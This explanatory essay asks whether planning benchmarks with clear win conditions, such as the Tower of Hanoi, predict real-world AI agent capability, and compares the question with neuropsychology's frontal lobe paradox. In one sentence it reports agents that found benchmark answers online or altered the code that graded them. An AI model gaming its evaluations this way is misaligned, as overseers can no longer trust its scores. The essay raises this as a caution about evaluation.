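# Do Planning Benchmarks with Clear Win Conditions Predict Real-World Agentic Capability?

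## Planning games, win conditions and the question of prediction

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. Researchers often measure it with planning benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems where a system chooses the actions and a program checks the result. Many of these problems are closed games, such as chess, the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The rules of a closed game define every possible position, every legal move and the win condition. The win condition is crisp, meaning that it is known in advance and a program can check whether the player has met it.

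Paid work rarely comes with a rule like that. Companies use AI systems to write software and deal with customers, and people who assess risk want to know whether a system could complete a long, harmful project on its own. Whether a score in a closed game predicts any of this is an empirical question. Neuropsychologists faced a similar question decades ago, when some patients with brain injuries solved tower puzzles normally but could not complete a simple shopping trip. They learned to judge whether a test predicts daily functioning separately from whether it resembles daily life.

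### A planning problem, worked through

A planning problem has an initial state, a set of actions and a goal test. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that passes the goal test, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken. Researchers often write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation that planning programs can read. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) lists the Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, among the usual test problems.

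In the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, for example, there are three pegs, A, B and C, and a small, a medium and a large disc start stacked on A. An action moves the top disc from one peg to another, but never onto a smaller disc. The goal test is whether all three discs are on C.

It helps to reason backwards. The large disc can reach C only when nothing lies on top of it and C is empty, so the other two must both be on B at that moment. Getting them there takes three moves, shifting the large disc takes one, and bringing the other two across on top of it takes three more. If three letters give the pegs of the small, medium and large disc in that order, the solution runs:

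AAA → CAA → CBA → BBA → BBC → ABC → ACC → CCC

That plan takes seven moves, the minimum for three discs (for n discs it is 2ⁿ − 1). The third move takes the small disc off C, the peg where it has to finish. A player who refused ever to move a disc off C could not solve the puzzle. The puzzle mostly tests whether a player can see that a step away from the goal is necessary before taking it.

### What the win condition gives the player

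Clear rules make a game easy to score, and they also help the player in five ways. The goal is plain from the start. There are few legal moves to choose from, only two or three in any position of the three-disc Tower of Hanoi. Progress is easy to measure, because the whole position is visible and, with only 27 possible positions, a program can count exactly how many moves remain. A signal marks the end, so the player knows when to stop. Finally, nobody disputes the score. Some benchmarks also score progress. *GameWorld* (2026), a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, records whether each run met its target and scores its progress from 0 to 1.

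In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps a model to be told a game's rules and win condition. They wrote 70 small text games that hid both, so the player had to find them by trial. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70. When it was given a short description of each game's rules and win condition, with no hints on strategy, it won 69. It had the list of available actions both times, so the gain came from knowing what the actions did and what the player was supposed to achieve.

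The supports come from the win condition, not from games as such. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes BASALT, a benchmark that is set in Minecraft but has tasks that are hard to specify. BASALT has no reward function, and people compare the results.

Organising an event is a real task that can be compared with the tower. AI Digest, which runs a public experiment called the AI Village, has twice had a group of AI models organise a gathering in San Francisco. In 2025, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the models chose the goal of celebrating a story with 100 people in person. In June 2026 the instruction was only "Organize an event!", and an experienced human organiser helped with the physical work. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026) describes the 2026 event in a machine-written day log.

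| Support | Three-disc tower | The event of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A stated goal | All discs on peg C | "An event": theme, size and guests left open |
| A list of legal moves | Two or three in each position | None; the models had to find out what they could book, buy or sign up for |
| Readable progress | Remaining moves countable | More than 70 people accepted the invitation, 15 came |
| A signal that the task is over | The last disc lands on C | Closing time ended the evening; nothing marked the point at which preparation was enough |
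| An undisputed score | Solved or not, and in how many moves | No agreed measure |

The 2025 event shows the effects of the gaps. OpenAI's o3 made up a budget and began looking for a venue based on it. A game engine would have rejected that move at once, but here the mistake surfaced only when a venue quoted $7,500. Later o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, and all four models spent four days looking for it while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The venue search ended because AI Digest's staff told the models to drop it and choose a park. The event drew 23 people, a clear failure against the target of 100, yet AI Digest celebrated it as the first event ever organised by AI. Both descriptions are fair, because the numeric target made the result checkable but didn't clarify how much the result was worth.

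### Agents, scaffolds and two kinds of difficulty

The systems in the AI Village are agents, meaning AI models that act through tools over many steps instead of giving a single answer. The software around the model is called its scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for both the tools, such as memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and the code that connects them to the model. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of agents that train other models, describes a loop in which the scaffold presents the current context, the model chooses a tool, and the scaffold runs it and returns the result for the next round. The scaffold also handles permissions and compresses the record when it grows too long. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

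Hard tasks are often called both long-horizon and open-ended, but the terms mean different things. A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps, so early choices and errors affect later ones. In an open-ended task, the agent must partly decide what to do, in what order, and when it is done. Choosing a leaving present for a colleague is open-ended but may take only four steps. In contrast, Monti and colleagues reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box and one goal, which leaves nothing to decide except how many times to push. The reasoning models they tested, including GPT-5, still got steadily worse once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. They attribute this to the models losing count. If the chance of a slip at each step is p, the chance of completing ℓ steps without one is about (1 − p)^ℓ. With a 2 percent slip rate, that is 60 percent over 25 steps and 13 percent over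 100. A benchmark can therefore be long-horizon but involve almost no planning, and a good result on it is evidence of reliable execution more than of judgement.

In open-ended work, an agent also has to decide whether the task can be done. Puzzle setters normally settle this in advance, so a player who knows that every puzzle has a solution never has to consider it. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) treats this decision as part of planning and includes 400 unsolvable cases to test it. When two requirements contradicted each other, GPT-5 correctly declined 80 percent of the time. When a necessary piece of information was missing, it declined only 40 percent of the time and produced a plan in the remaining cases. The twelve models tested varied widely on missing information. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, declining in 65 percent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined in 19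 percent.

### From a game score to real work

Forecasters and risk assessors have good practical reasons for relying on games. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which launched a platform for matches between AI models in August 2025, gives several: success is unambiguous, difficulty rises with the strength of the opponent, and the organisers can play more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. A forecaster who wants to extend a trend needs the same measurement on many models over several years, and a game provides it just by running the models. An assessor needs a harmless substitute for a real cyberattack, since they cannot let an agent attempt one to see how far it gets.

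Measuring performance on long tasks directly is expensive by comparison. METR, a research group, times human programmers on tasks and then gives AI models the same tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays at least $50 an hour. METR might also struggle to find someone with the right skills to spend a month on it.

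Inferring real-world performance from a game score takes three steps: from the score to ability in the game, from that ability to ability elsewhere, and from ability elsewhere to performance in use. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the general form of such arguments as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measurement on a set of models, A is the extra assumptions and I is the conclusion. Following the psychologist Michael Kane, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the whole argument may fail if one step does, even if the others are sound.

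A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's ability. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple repeating solution that appears in many textbooks, so a model may print the seven moves for the three-disk version without searching for them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which agents found the answers online or altered the code that graded them. It also reports scores that were too low because tools were missing or the grading program had a bug.

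Scores also depend on the scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran the same models under different scaffolds on a benchmark for AI assistants, and the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus varied by as much as 28 percentage points. Sources differ on whether scaffolds matter less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports coding scores from 33.6 to 53.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, those figures pool two versions of Opus and cover fewer scaffolds for the newer models. In Starace's controlled comparison, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions. It is therefore safer to assume that a score from one scaffold may be quite inaccurate.

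Google links ability in games to ability elsewhere by analogy, saying that planning and adapting under pressure in a game resembles the thinking that hard problems in science and business require. But the same article notes that specialised chess engines had played at a superhuman level for years and would have beaten every general-purpose model of the time. Those engines cannot run a business, so skill at a game can evidently exist without broader ability. General-purpose models may be different, since the same model plays chess and writes emails, but that needs its own evidence. Google has since conceded part of the point by adding poker and the bluffing game Werewolf to the platform in February 2026. Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* gives the reason that real decisions seldom come with the perfect information of a chessboard, though both new games still have fixed rules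 and a winner.

A system that is able to do a task can still fail in use, either because something in the setting stops it or because it causes damage while doing the task. Kirgis and colleagues list web agents halted by pop-up windows and customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. Lee adds that goals at work often shift while the work is going on, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and the real tasks they perform reliably.

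A crisp win condition strengthens the step from score to ability, because it removes arguments about marking. It does nothing for the other two.

### Ranking and level

People who say that game scores "predict" real-world capability may mean that systems with higher scores also do better at real work, or that a score shows how much real work a system can do. People often cite evidence for the first claim as if it supported the second.

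In other kinds of testing, too, rankings can agree even when scores differ. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures gathered in the same way, models scored about 11 to 14 percent worse but kept the same order. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real requests from scientists, three AI judges graded 1,602 runs and ranked them almost identically (an agreement of 0.955, where 1 is perfect), but they disagreed about how good the work was. Two of the nine models tested reached 8 on the scale according to two of the judges, but none did according to the third.

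The gap between scores at different levels also varies by model, so subtracting a constant won't convert one score into another. Sun and colleagues asked models either for a complete plan in advance or for the next few actions in a task already under way, and the two settings ranked the models in much the same order. GPT-5 got 74.5 percent of the complete plans and 77.4 percent of the next actions right, while the older GPT-4o got 19.5 percent and 57.6 percent. Someone who saw only the next-action scores would have ranked these two models correctly but greatly overestimated GPT-4o's ability to plan a whole task.

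Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A company choosing between two models for the same job needs only a ranking. A forecaster predicting when agents will be able to run a month-long project needs an estimate of the level of capability, and so does an assessor deciding whether a system has become dangerous.

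## Patients who pass planning tests and fail at everyday errands

Some people with damage to the front of the brain do well on tests of reasoning and planning but cannot manage their own affairs. One of the best known is EVR, an accountant whose case Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published in 1985. Surgeons had removed a tumour pressing on both his frontal lobes, along with some brain tissue. His IQ was still well above average afterwards, and he passed the standard tests for frontal damage. He went back to accounting, but soon entered a home-building partnership with a former coworker of questionable reputation and went bankrupt. He then lost one job after another, and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner.

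The prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just behind the forehead, supports the executive functions, the mental processes that set goals, order actions, hold intentions and correct errors. EVR's damage was mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, its lower middle region. Tranel and colleagues report in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that patients with damage there often score normally on the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the player moves coloured balls between pegs to match a target arrangement. Some of the patients with the worst problems in daily life have excellent results across the whole range of laboratory tests.

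Clinicians call this the frontal lobe paradox. Elkana (2024), in *Navigating the "frontal lobe paradox"*, cites uses of the idea from the 1980s and an older name, the "knowing-doing dissociation", from 1964. The older name is more informative because these patients can often explain what they plan to do, and can remember afterwards what they did, but don't carry out the plan.

The paradox can be dangerous when a short conversation decides what care someone gets. According to an article in The Conversation, social workers and care managers in England and Wales usually judge whether a person has the mental capacity to refuse help, and they tend to rely on a brief interview. One woman with a significant brain injury persuaded several professionals that she could live safely alone, but she could not make her own meals or remember to take lifesaving medication, and she died at home soon afterwards.

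### The Multiple Errands and Six Elements tests

A life history like EVR's shows that something is wrong but not what. Bankruptcy has many causes, and researchers can't put healthy people through the same events for comparison. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) therefore designed two tests that kept some of the open-endedness of daily life but could still be scored.

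The Multiple Errands Test took place in a London shopping street. Each participant had a list of errands and a card with a few simple rules, such as spending as little money as possible. Some errands were small purchases, such as a brown loaf, and others involved finding something out, such as the information needed to send a postcard. Each errand was easy for an adult who can read and count, but the hard part was choosing an order, noticing that a shop on the way would also serve a later errand, and keeping to the rules throughout.

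Observers count four kinds of error: inefficiencies, rule breaks, interpretation failures and task failures. An inefficiency is a missed chance to use a better strategy, such as making two trips where one would do. An interpretation failure means the participant misunderstood what an errand required, and a task failure means they left an errand undone or did it unsatisfactorily. Tranel and colleagues later ran a close copy of the test in an American shopping mall and counted 11 tasks: six purchases, four pieces of information to obtain and one required check-in.

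The Six Elements Test presents the same problem indoors. The participant has 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks and can switch whenever they choose, subject to some rules about order and timing. Doing well depends on leaving each task early enough to do some of the next.

These tests have clear goals. Participants get a list of every errand, and anyone can check whether they have bought a brown loaf. But unlike in a tower puzzle, no rules set out the possible moves, and participants get no cue in the street to drop one errand and start another.

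Shallice and Burgess tested three patients with traumatic injuries involving the prefrontal cortex. All three had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on individual tasks. But they all scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations.

Only two of the three patients did well on other tests of frontal-lobe function. Retellings tend to omit this. In *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, Shallice and Cipolotti describe all three as performing well on a wide range of such tests, even though Shallice co-wrote the original study. The third patient is a much weaker example, because someone who fails some structured tests as well as the errands may simply have a broader impairment.

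Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, name three of the conventional tests on which the 1991 patients generally did well. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person uses the examiner's feedback to work out the rule for sorting cards and to notice when it changes. In verbal fluency tests, the person produces as many words as possible of a given kind, such as words beginning with S. In Part B of the Trail Making Test, the person joins numbers and letters in alternating order. All three tests involve one task at a time, with an examiner sitting opposite. Tranel and colleagues provide plainer evidence on tower puzzles in particular, reporting normal Tower of London scores among patients with ventromedial damage.

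### From three patients to larger groups

Three people cannot show how common the pattern is, because researchers choose single cases to publish for their theoretical interest. Strategy application disorder is another name for this combination of normal test scores and a disorganised daily life. In *Strategy application disorder*, Burgess (2000) concedes that good cases are rare in the literature but argues that group studies confirm the pattern.

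The most useful of these is *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* (2003). Alderman, Burgess and colleagues gave an easier version of the errands to 46 healthy people and to the mix of neurological patients that a clinic normally sees. The patients did worse, even after adjusting for IQ. Among the healthy people, age and how often they asked for help best predicted a poor result.

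Some patients broke the rules and others did not get the errands done, and the two patterns went with different everyday symptoms. Alderman and colleagues suggest that poor memory and difficulty getting started are independent causes. The role of memory is surprising because Shallice and Burgess had excluded memory problems in their three patients in 1991. It seems that people can fail the same errands for different reasons, and the reason in a few carefully chosen cases may not be the usual one.

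Many of the patients passed traditional frontal tests but failed the errands. This pattern was strongly associated with the problems that observers saw in the patients' daily lives, which suggests that the errands detected something real that the other tests had missed. The failures alone would not have shown this, because any test catches more people when it is made harder.

Tranel and colleagues compared more carefully defined groups: nine patients with ventromedial damage on both sides, eight with prefrontal damage elsewhere, 17 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex and 20 healthy people. The three patient groups did not differ significantly on card sorting, trail making or the other standard tests, and no group's average fell in the impaired range. In the mall, the ventromedial patients failed more errands than the healthy people. They also made more total errors than the healthy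 people or the patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. Group membership accounted for about a third of the variation in failed errands (η² = 0.338).

Two details weaken this result. The ventromedial patients did not differ significantly from the eight with other prefrontal damage, so the study is better evidence of a gap between test and errand performance than that ventromedial damage in particular causes it. The Six Elements Test also did not separate the groups. The ventromedial patients attempted 3.7 of the six tasks on average and the healthy people 4.9, a difference that could be chance in groups of this size. Tranel and colleagues conclude that the two tests take a lot of time and may not add enough to the conventional ones to be worth including in a standard assessment.

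### Why the errands go wrong

One common explanation is that the examiner does part of the patient's work during a test by saying what the task is and when to begin, keeping other demands away, and announcing the end. An interview helps in a similar way, because each question prompts the next answer. According to the article in The Conversation, even the routine of a rehabilitation ward can in effect substitute for a patient's frontal lobes, and the problem appears only when the patient goes home.

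Elkana proposes deliberately withdrawing that help. The clinician asks for a cup of coffee, gives no further guidance, and watches whether the person finds out where the kitchen is, boils the water, chooses the milk and looks for a spoon. The drawback is that there are no norms for how well most people do, so Elkana suggests recording success or failure and the kinds of error instead.

Shallice and Burgess proposed, more specifically, that the patients could form an intention but could not revive it after a delay unless something in the scene signalled it. If someone has to buy a stamp and be at a meeting point at three o'clock, walking past the post office may remind them of the stamp, but nothing there will remind them of the meeting, which they have to remember on their own while busy with something else. Tower puzzles rarely demand this, because the pieces and the target stay in view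 and the player has no other task to break away from.

Some later experiments support this account. Shallice and Cipolotti describe a 2011 study in which 45 patients had to press a key every 30 seconds while doing another task, with a stopwatch to help them. The eight patients with damage to area 10, at the front of the brain, pressed the key every 48 seconds on average, while the others pressed it every 32. On control tasks that did not involve time, the eight did as well as anyone. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients managed several tasks better when an occasional sound interrupted them and directed their attention back to the overall goal. This suggests that their trouble was probably due in part to not reminding themselves of the goal.

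The lack of a cue is unlikely to be the whole problem. Smith and colleagues had people repeat a small task 4, 6 or 12 times before a deliberately faint cue on the screen signalled a switch to another. Patients took 0.66 seconds longer to respond to the switch after 12 repetitions than after 4, while healthy people took no longer. So even with a cue, patients found it harder to leave a task after spending longer on it.

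In *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking*, Burgess, Veitch and colleagues (2000) gave 60 patients and 60 people of matching age and IQ a procedure that separated failures in learning and remembering the tasks from failures in planning them. Shallice and Cipolotti report that, among patients whose memory was intact, poor overall performance went with damage towards the front and middle of the frontal lobes.

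Another possibility is that some patients can't come up with a new approach. Shallice and Cipolotti describe an architect who had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe. He had an IQ of 125 and kept the basic skills of his profession, but could no longer work effectively as an architect. Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman, who studied him, thought he could still develop an idea in more detail but could not move from one idea to a different kind of idea. This account doesn't involve forgetting an intention, so it may describe a separate problem that causes similar trouble at work.

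A structured test can sometimes reveal this kind of weakness. In the Hayling Sentence Completion Test, the examiner reads a sentence with its last word missing, and the person must complete it with an unrelated word. Healthy people soon learn to have a word ready before the sentence begins, for example by choosing an object in the room. In a study of 91 patients, those with damage towards the front of the brain used such strategies far less often, and their error scores were more than double those of patients with damage further back. Tranel and colleagues give another example, the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks and must learn from their wins and losses which decks pay off. The task detects poor decision-making in patients with ventromedial damage remarkably well, although researchers had done little to compare its scores with real-world behaviour. Both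 tasks are artificial and have fixed rules, but how much they leave the player to work out seems to be what matters, and a test with clear scoring can still leave a lot open.

### What a dissociation can prove

Patients who pass card sorting but fail the errands show a dissociation, meaning that one ability is intact while another, expected to go with it, is impaired. The two tests may depend on different mental processes, but researchers first need to rule out a simpler explanation.

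Patients might pass card sorting and fail the errands simply because the errands need more of the same general mental capacity. Suppose card sorting needs 50 units of it and the errands need 80. A patient left with 65 units after an injury will pass the first and fail the second. But if this explanation were right, no patient could fail card sorting and pass the errands, because anyone with 80 units also has 50.

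In a double dissociation, some patients show one pattern and others show the reverse. Bell and Halligan (2009) describe this as evidence of two functionally independent processes. It is stronger evidence than a single dissociation because a difference in difficulty between the tasks can't produce it. Shallice and Cipolotti report this kind of comparison between seven frontal patients with damage to area 10 and eight without it. The seven were worse than the eight at managing several tasks, but less impaired at abstract reasoning and at holding back an automatic response.

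Shallice and Cipolotti also report a 2007 study that is more directly relevant to the difference between closed and open problems. Goel and colleagues gave 18 patients with frontal damage short reasoning questions. Some had a definite answer. For example, if Ann is taller than Bea, and Bea is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat. Others didn't give enough information for an answer, such as whether Bea is taller than Cat if Ann is taller than both. Patients with damage on the left did worse on the first kind, and patients with damage on the right did much worse on the second. Shallice and Cipolotti connect this with their distinction between well-structured problems, such as chess or the Tower of Hanoi, and less well-structured ones, such as planning a meal for guests. The result fits that distinction, but they consider the study too small for strong conclusions. Short questions about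 height are also very different from everyday tasks such as cooking dinner.

A single dissociation shows that passing the first test does not guarantee success on the second task. Someone deciding whether EVR should run a business doesn't need to know whether the tasks depend on separate brain systems or one is just harder, because the test result would be equally misleading either way. But individual cases can't show how common the pattern is. If one patient in a thousand shows it, the structured test is still a good guide for nearly everyone, but if one in three does, it is a poor guide. Finding out which is true requires correlating test scores with daily functioning across many people.

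### Tower scores and intelligence after frontal damage

As a group, patients with frontal damage do worse than healthy people on tower puzzles, so EVR and the 1991 patients are not typical. In 1990 Adrian Owen and colleagues gave a computerised Tower of London to 26 patients who had undergone frontal-lobe surgery, and the patients needed more moves than matched healthy people. They thought for a normal amount of time before the first move, but for longer than normal after it.

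Shallice and Cipolotti describe two larger studies, one of the Tower of London with 61 patients and one of the Tower of Hanoi with 59. Both included counterintuitive problems, in which the player must move a piece away from its final peg early on, like the small disc that leaves peg C in the three-disc puzzle. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe showed a specific impairment in both studies. In the Tower of Hanoi study, it appeared only on the counterintuitive problems, and only when they came relatively early in the session.

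A poor tower score after a frontal injury is therefore informative, but a good score can be misleading. Tower puzzles seem to depend heavily on the left side of the frontal lobes, so a person whose injury lies elsewhere may solve them normally and still have serious difficulties. Of the patients studied in 1991, only one had damage that researchers could locate well, and it was at the very front of both frontal lobes.

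John Duncan's research group has found evidence against another objection, that the errands only measure intelligence indirectly. Psychologists measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with puzzles such as finding the next shape in a series. Brain damage often reduces it, and a less intelligent person might well organise a shopping trip badly. In several groups of patients, lower fluid intelligence largely explained poor performance on card sorting, verbal fluency and trail making. Once the researchers allowed for it, patients and healthy people performed about equally on those tests. It did not explain why patients did badly on the Hotel task, a more realistic version of the Six Elements Test.

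Smith and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the comparison with 32 patients and 30 healthy people. In their version of the Hotel task, the participant imagines a job interview at a hotel and has nine minutes for three sorting jobs, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order. That is too little time to finish any of them, and the participant must do some of each and divide the time as equally as possible. A clock on the table faces away, so the participant has to remember to turn it round and look.

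The ideal is 180 seconds on each job, and the score is the sum of the deviations from it:

score = |t₁ − 180| + |t₂ − 180| + |t₃ − 180|

Someone who never leaves the first job scores 360 + 180 + 180 = 720. Someone who spends 345 seconds on the first job, 165 on the second and 30 on the third scores 330, which is close to the patients' average.

| Measure | Patients | Healthy people | Difference remains after allowing for fluid intelligence? |
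|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (IQ) | 96 | 107 | – |
| Hotel task: deviation from equal times | 335 seconds | 158 seconds | Yes |
| Questions about everyday situations: errors | 17% | 12% | Yes |
| Extra time to switch after a long spell on one task | 0.66 seconds | 0.00 seconds | Yes |

Fluid intelligence played some part. People with higher scores on it tended to divide their time better (r = −0.34), and the difference between the groups on the Hotel task shrank, but did not disappear, after adjustment for fluid intelligence. Together with the adjustment for IQ by Alderman and colleagues, this is good evidence that general intelligence does not explain everything that goes wrong in open-ended tasks. If anything, the structured tests resemble intelligence tests more than the errands do.

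Smith and colleagues also looked for a single cause behind the failures and did not find one. Performance on the Hotel task was not significantly related to the amount of damage in either of the two brain networks they examined. The six patients who did worst on the realistic tasks, relative to their intelligence, had injuries scattered across the brain. Patients who did poorly on one realistic task did not reliably do poorly on another. The researchers conclude that such tasks can go wrong in many ways because they combine many mental processes, and that different patients probably fail for different reasons.

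This last conclusion needs some caution. With 32 patients, a correlation below about 0.35 is indistinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a modest shared ability. The correlations between the Hotel task and the two measures from the everyday questions were 0.23 and 0.31. But if Smith and colleagues are right, everyday planning is not a single faculty that a better test could isolate, and a patient who divides the nine minutes perfectly may still fail at everyday errands.

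## Veridicality and verisimilitude: two arguments that a test predicts daily life

A psychologist can argue in two ways that a test predicts daily life. The first appeals to veridicality, which is how well the test's scores reflect or predict what people do outside the clinic. The second appeals to verisimilitude, which is the extent to which the test resembles the tasks of daily life. The neuropsychologists Franzen and Wilhelm named the two properties in 1996. *Neuropsychology and the Prediction of Everyday Functioning* (Marcotte, Schmitter-Edgecombe and colleagues, 2022) gives these definitions.

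The two properties need different evidence. To establish veridicality, researchers choose a criterion, the real-world outcome that the score is supposed to predict, such as whether someone keeps a job or takes the right pills. They then measure how closely scores follow it. Verisimilitude, according to *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, has no empirical indicator and rests on someone's judgement of how lifelike the test is. Psychologists use "ecological validity" for either property, often without saying which they mean.

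### Four combinations

A test can have either property without the other. The simplified Multiple Errands Test has both, at least for neurological patients. It involves real shopping, and Alderman and colleagues linked failures on it to patients' everyday problems.

In Part B of the Trail Making Test, people join numbers and letters in alternating order, which few ever need to do in daily life. But Marcotte and colleagues describe a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in which this test was the best predictor of everyday functioning in people with mild cognitive impairment. It is hard to say why, because researchers have variously called it a measure of visual scanning, speed, mental flexibility and switching between tasks, and it probably involves all of them. A clinician can use a predictor like this without knowing why it works, but will find it hard to tell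 when it is about to stop working.

In 2009, by contrast, Chevignard and colleagues compared scores on a lifelike test with two measures of daily functioning and found no association with either. They still called the test ecologically valid, although their own definition required a test to predict such outcomes. The null result hardly supports that claim, though one such result doesn't prove that the test predicts nothing.

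Some laboratory measures have neither property. After a mistake on a rapid reaction task, people usually respond a little more slowly on the next trial, and psychologists use the size of this "post-error slowing" to measure how well someone monitors their own errors. Hardly anything in daily life resembles such a task. *Error monitoring and daily life executive functioning* found that post-error slowing was weakly associated with planning and not associated with the other measures of executive functioning or real-world behaviour.

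| | Evidence that it predicts daily life | Little or no such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Resembles daily life** | Simplified Multiple Errands Test | The lifelike test of 2009 |
| **Doesn't resemble daily life** | Trail Making Test, Part B | Post-error slowing |

A test's place in this table can depend on who takes it and which outcome researchers compare it with. A test that predicts which brain-injured patients will need help at home may give a clinician no useful information about healthy people, because nearly all of them pass it.

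### How well structured tests predict everyday functioning

Despite cases like EVR's, studies of larger groups have found that structured tests of executive functions have some use outside the clinic. In 2003 Naomi Chaytor and Maureen Schmitter-Edgecombe reviewed the research and concluded that many neuropsychological tests predict everyday cognitive skills moderately well. Prediction was best when the test and the outcome concerned the same ability, such as memory. The review covered only six studies of executive tests. According to *Ecological Validity of Virtual Reality Daily Living Activities Screening for Early Dementia*, scores in those studies correlated with ratings by clinicians and relatives, but not significantly with self-reports.

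Marcotte and colleagues report meta-analyses in which cognitive tests account for 21 to 27 percent of the variance in everyday functioning, although single studies range from 0 to 80 percent. Chaytor, Schmitter-Edgecombe and Burr (2006), in *Improving the ecological validity of executive functioning assessment*, found 18 to 20 percent for four executive tests taken together. The tests were trail making, card sorting, word fluency and the Stroop test, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

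For a single score, the variance explained is the square of the correlation r, so 25 percent corresponds to r = 0.5. Suppose that test scores and everyday functioning both follow a bell curve, and pick two people at random. The chance that the one with the higher score also functions better is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

When test scores correlate with daily functioning at r = 0.5, the higher scorer of two people also functions better two times in three, compared with one in two for a coin toss. The score is less helpful for estimating how well a particular person functions. The typical error is √(1 − r²), or 87 percent, of what it would be if the clinician guessed the average for everyone.

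Research on driving has this limit. Several studies have found that neuropsychological tests modestly predict driving ability, but Marcotte and colleagues note that most of them provide no cut-off score a clinician could use to decide whether a particular person is fit to drive.

Some of the remaining variance depends on how people live, so better tests would not account for all of it. Chaytor and colleagues tried to improve prediction by also assessing people's compensatory strategies and the mental demands of their surroundings. Someone with a poor memory may take every pill on time with an alarm, but fail a memory test in a clinic where alarms aren't allowed. A mild decline may go unnoticed in a routine job but be obvious in one that keeps changing. The psychologist Gerald Goldstein distinguished ability, which is what a person can do, from function, which is what they do in a given setting.

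Some evidence suggests that measuring compensation improves prediction. Marcotte and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which observing the strategies people used in the real world helped researchers predict who would remember to complete an everyday task, even after controlling for general cognition, questionnaires and practical tests. Beech's *Real-World Compensatory Strategy Use in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* found that the quality of people's strategies also improved predictions of how accurately they completed such a task.

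### Building tests backwards from behaviour

Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006), in *The case for the development and use of "ecologically valid" measures*, argue that clinicians could do better than the traditional tests because those tests were never designed for clinical use. Card sorting and the Stroop test came almost by coincidence from experiments based on ideas that psychologists have largely abandoned, and the Tower of London also began outside the clinic. Burgess and colleagues think these tests are useful but may not be the best for predicting how a patient will manage in daily life.

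They propose a "function-led" approach. As Parsons (2016) describes it, the designer starts from an observable everyday behaviour and works backwards to the actions that produce it, both in healthy people and in people with impairments. A traditional designer starts with a mental ability, such as holding back an automatic response, and looks for a task that isolates it. A function-led designer might watch people cook a meal for guests, notice that they have to start the potatoes before the fish and check the oven while talking to someone, and build a test with the same demands.

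Burgess and colleagues give the Multiple Errands and Six Elements Tests as examples, and they expect the results of such tests to be easier to interpret. If a patient never leaves the first of six tasks, the clinician has some idea of what may happen at home, but the clinician would need a theory to connect a number of card-sorting errors with behavior there.

### Goldberg's other meaning of "veridical"

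The neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg has a different objection to traditional tests. He also calls them "veridical", but not because they predict daily life. In *Adaptive versus Veridical Decision Making and the Frontal Lobes*, Goldberg and Podell define a veridical decision as one whose correct answer depends on the situation and not on who is deciding, in contrast to adaptive decisions, which depend on the person's own priorities.

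In *Agent-Centered Decision Making in Normal and Abnormal Cognition*, Podell, Funk and Goldberg (2012) call the second type "agent-centered". In their examples, working out the weekday of 15 September 4937 is veridical, however hard it may be, while choosing between medical school and engineering school, or between duck and steak, is agent-centered. They argue that the prefrontal cortex is especially important for agent-centered decisions, but that nearly all the standard tests of it have correct answers. They count the Iowa Gambling Task among these tests because some of its decks are objectively better than others.

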